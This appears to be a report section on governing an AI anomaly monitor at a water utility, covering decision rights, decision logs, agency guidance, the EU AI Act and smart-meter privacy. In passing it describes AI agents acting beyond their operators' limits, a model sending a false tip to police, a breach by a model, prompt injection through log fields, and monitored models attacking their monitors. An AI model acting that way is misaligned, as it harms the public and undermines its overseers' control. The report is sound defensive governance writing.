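CISA and its partner agencies recommend clear roles for everyone who develops, runs or uses an AI system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They want the chief executive and the head of information security committed to the arrangement, and they include suppliers in it. They don't say who should hold which power. For the example utility, a reasonable division is:

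| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Set the alert threshold | Head of operations | Must sign for the expected misses as well as the workload |
| Approve retraining | A senior engineer who did not train the detector | Sees the test results and the list of training data first |
| Switch the monitor off | The shift supervisor | Needs no permission, but only the head of operations can switch it back on |
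| Investigate misses | A reliability engineer from maintenance | Can read every log but can't change the detector |
| Audit the monitor | The internal auditor | Reports to the board, with a budget that the monitoring team does not control |

The head of operations should be responsible for the alert threshold because that person answers for both false alarms and missed problems. The team that runs the detector would have a reason to set the threshold high, since high precision makes its product look good. A security team might set it too low if somebody else has to handle the alerts.

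The supervisor should be able to switch off the monitor at any time without approval, because fixed limits and local controllers keep working without it. Waiting to reach a manager at night could do more harm than a few hours of weaker detection. An intruder would also want the monitor off, so the supervisor should have to use an authenticated login, and the auditor should be told each time the monitor is switched off.

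The engineer who investigates misses should come from outside the monitoring team, because the most likely causes include a badly set threshold or a rule that the team muted. Each role also needs a named deputy. A small company without five suitable people could combine some roles, but the auditor should have no other role. Two neighbouring companies could audit each other.

If the supplier can change the model or the threshold remotely, it can make decisions that the table assigns to the head of operations and the senior engineer. The contract should require their approval before such a change takes effect.

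### What the decision log must hold

After a serious miss, an inquiry will want to know what the monitor had received, what it did, what the staff saw and who decided. For the 03:12 message to the pump controller, the log might hold:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Unusual connection to pump-controller-08, 5 October, 03:12:41, with its score |
| Versions in force | Detector, threshold, muted rules, language model and its instructions |
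| Evidence | A copy of each record the agent read, marked with its source |
| Searches | Every search, including those that failed, found nothing or were refused |
| Agent's output | The verdict and reasons, word for word |
| Review | The reviewer's name, the times at which that person saw the records and the verdict, and the record cited for the decision |
| Action | Alert kept open; engineer phoned at 03:40; no automatic block |
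| Outcome | The confirmed cause, who confirmed it and when |

The agent's exact words matter because they may be impossible to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a workshop that the US standards agency NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. They raised the problem that an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time an inquiry starts.

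A miss that raised no alert would not appear in such a log, so the utility should also store the detector's score for every sensor-hour. Storage costs are no reason to leave out the scores or the evidence for each alert. At 20 bytes each, 1.2 million scores a day take up less than 9 gigabytes a year. An hour of readings from 50 sensors takes up about 1 megabyte, so storing that evidence for 142 alerts a day adds about 52 gigabytes a year.

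The monitor should be able to add log entries but not change them, and it shouldn't be the only system that writes them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and relying on logs from the systems that received those actions. If the agent's log shows that it only read the duty roster, the roster system's log should confirm it.

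The same article gives some idea of how long to keep these records. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by one of its models. The back door in SolarWinds' software stayed hidden for about nine months. Keeping the records for two years would cover all three delays with some margin.

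### What nine agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies is the closest thing to a rulebook for AI in industrial plants. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI**, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. **Consider whether to use it in the plant**, by examining the business case, the data, the suppliers and the difficulty of fitting it into older systems.
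3. **Establish governance and assurance**, which covers roles, testing, audits and compliance.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes**, so that people can follow what the AI does and the plant survives its failure.

Under the second principle, operators first consider whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises them to use AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. This advice supports starting with fixed limits and control charts.

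The most useful part for a buyer concerns suppliers. Some equipment now arrives with AI built in, and it may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to demand:

- a contract that states exactly which AI features the product has;
- a list of its software components, and details of where its models come from and where they run;
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
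- a data policy that covers where the operator's data go and whether the supplier may train on them;
- an answer to whether the product can run on site, without a constant connection to the supplier;
- control over when to switch the AI features off.

The third demand goes beyond ordinary practice, in which suppliers disclose security holes. A model that starts to miss slow leaks after an update has no security hole, so without this clause the supplier might not report the problem to anyone.

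The agencies leave nearly every number to the operator, including the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses and the point at which to fall back on systems without AI.

Their worked example shows how easily such a plan can leave out missed failures. An invented organisation wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and measures success by 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. The plan calls for "reliable" failure detection but sets no limit on missed failures, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. A utility that copies this template should add a minimum recall and say how it will measure recall.

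The guidance is voluntary and overrides no existing law. The agencies concede that current international standards for AI mostly suit office systems, that AI decisions can be hard to trace in an audit, and that AI may not meet the safety certification that plants need. Several companies that sell security products to plants contributed to the text, including Darktrace, Fortinet and Nozomi Networks.

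CISA (2026) announced separate joint guidance in May, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which is relevant to a language model that investigates alerts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into law. It places the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in the explanatory text before the articles, describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as one example.

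If the example utility were in the EU, its monitor would therefore be a strong candidate. The main duties fall on the provider, usually the supplier, and on the deployer, here the utility:

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, overrule and stop it | Assign people who have the competence, training and authority |
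| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions and watch how the system performs |
| Cybersecurity | Guard against contaminated training data and misleading inputs, among other attacks | Report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities |

A utility that builds its own monitor takes on the provider's duties as well.

The oversight article requires the system to help its overseers stay aware of automation bias. The experiments above suggest that awareness alone won't be enough. The deployer's duty to give overseers authority is more promising, because it helps meet one of the conditions under which review seems to work.

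The accuracy duty sets no minimum figure. A supplier could meet part of it by stating an F1 score from a public benchmark, which would be a poor guide to performance on the utility's own pipes. The utility should ask for recall on each kind of event at its own alert budget. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also weak, since the SolarWinds intrusion lasted longer than that.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. A monitor that the utility orders now will probably still be running then, so the contract should already require the logs, controls and accuracy figures. Systems on the market before the duties begin generally come under them only after a significant change in design. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

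### A monitor that watches for both leaks and intruders

Recital 55 also states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A program that only looks for intruders in network logs would therefore not count as one, even at a waterworks.

The example utility's monitor looks for burst mains and low chlorine as well as intruders, so it isn't solely for cybersecurity and can't rely on this exclusion. To be covered, it still has to meet the definition of a safety component, and some of its functions may not. Detecting small leaks to save water protects the company's budget more than public health. It is much harder to argue that the definition excludes a detector that warns of contamination, or of a pressure drop that could let dirty groundwater into the pipes.

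The utility could split the monitor into a process product and a security product, so that the high-risk rules applied only to the first. But separate products could miss messages like the one at 03:12, which looked suspicious only alongside the pressure reading and the camera frame. If the security product sent its scores to the process monitor, a regulator might reasonably treat the two as one system. It seems safer to keep the combined monitor and apply the high-risk duties to all of it. A recital guides interpretation but does not have the legal force of an article, so a company that wants to rely on the exclusion should take legal advice.

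A utility could also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the middle column, by changing the supplier's intended purpose for a system. For example, a company might sell an intrusion detector for cybersecurity only, and the utility's engineers might feed it pressure readings to warn of contamination.

The Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so an alarm that goes off at a fixed chlorine limit is probably not AI under the Act.

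A purely defensive tool is still subject to other laws. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers drinking-water suppliers above a certain size. Their management must approve and oversee security measures. The suppliers must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, so a decision log that takes a week to assemble would be too late for either.

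### Standards from NIST and ETSI

NIST is still drafting one of the technical standards behind these rules, a profile that applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and it gives each item a suggested priority from 1 to 3. Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that NIST planned to publish the initial public draft in 2026. That would still be a draft, so a utility can use the profile as a checklist but shouldn't write it into a contract as a settled standard.

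The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, or TS 104 223, in 2025 and has since turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223. CISA and its partners list the specification among the leading technical standards. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. They separate the duties of developers from those of system operators and the people who control data, which makes those duties easier to put into a contract. For example, operators must log system and user actions so that somebody can investigate an incident. Following ETSI's standard will probably not be enough to show compliance with the AI Act, because two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards meant to support it.

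Even good standards can't supply methods that don't exist yet. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even shared terminology as still at an early stage.

### The incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" in the title refers to ordinary AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" in most documents.

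The ten voluntary practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
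| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and said the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. A water company that uses a language model to triage alerts only partly fits that audience, but several details of the practices suit it well.

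National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should keep agents from reaching the monitoring processes and logs, and treat text from a monitored model as a possible attack on the monitor. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Investigators should also have people verify key facts and use a model from a different family to cross-check them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a policy for shutting agents down if the monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. The utility's triage agent should therefore lose any power to act when its activity log stops.

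The definitions fit a utility less well. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. National Law Review explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. TechRadar criticises this as a blind spot, and also objects that the practices address AI developers more than the outside organisations their agents have harmed. The agencies have a reason for the distinction, since an agent that breaks its limits unprompted needs a different remedy from one that an attacker has tricked. But an injected instruction in a log field is one of the most likely causes of failure in the utility's agent. The utility's incident plan should cover both cases and start with the same steps, because staff will not know at first which one they are dealing with.

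MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. NIST is also considering changes to its guidance on managing logs. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May workshop wanted contracts to address incident notices and suppliers' responsibilities more fully.

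The October practices are voluntary, but the lawyer Frances M. Green, writing in National Law Review, expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If she is right, a utility that chooses not to follow a practice should at least record why.

### What a smart meter reveals about a household

Longer logs and more data make a monitor easier to investigate, but some of those data describe people. The utility's 50,000 sensors measure pipes and tanks. If it also installed smart water meters in homes, hourly readings would show when each household got up, went to bed and was away. A burglar with access to those readings could identify an empty house from two weeks of zeros.

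Electricity readings reveal more when they are taken more often. Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues showed in *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012) that readings taken every two seconds could be used to identify what was playing on a television, because some sets use more power for bright scenes than for dark ones.

Police have already used water data as evidence. In a murder investigation in Bentonville, Arkansas, they obtained smart-meter records showing that a suspect's house used 140 gallons (about 530 litres) of water between one and three in the morning. They argued that he had been washing away evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charge in 2017.

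In 2018, a US federal appeals court ruled that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search under the US Constitution when its city-owned utility routinely read homes' electricity meters every 15 minutes, because the readings revealed what happened inside. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was collecting the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave police easier access to the data. A utility that shortens its reading interval to help an anomaly detector could therefore change its legal position.

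In the EU, readings linked to a household are usually personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation limits the utility to the data it needs for a stated purpose. The utility should work out what data each task requires, because saying that data might be useful for detection is a poor statement of purpose.

To find leaks in the street, the monitor doesn't need individual households' readings. Suppose that 12 m³ of water an hour flows into a district of 500 homes at 3 a.m., and that the home meters together record 4 m³. The monitor can work out from these two totals that the other 8 m³ is probably leaking. The meters or a local gateway can add up the readings before sending anything. The groups of homes should stay fixed, because anyone who obtained one total for 500 homes and another for 499 of them could subtract to find the missing household's use.

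Detecting a leak inside a customer's home requires very little data from that home. The meter can check whether the flow has stopped at any time in the past 24 hours and send a single warning if it hasn't. To detect tampering, the monitor needs the meter's status messages but not its consumption readings.

Privacy duties also limit the rule that the monitor should keep raw data from around the time of every alert. National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how they will keep evidence while meeting their privacy duties and deletion schedules. The utility could store household readings separately, delete them after a few weeks, and keep them longer only for a named investigation and with the auditor's approval.

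Staff also have a claim to privacy. The decision log records how long each reviewer spent on every alert, which a manager could use to rank employees by speed. Reviewers who knew this would have good reason to agree quickly with the machine. The utility should tell them what the log contains and allow its use for investigating incidents and workloads, but not for setting individual speed targets.
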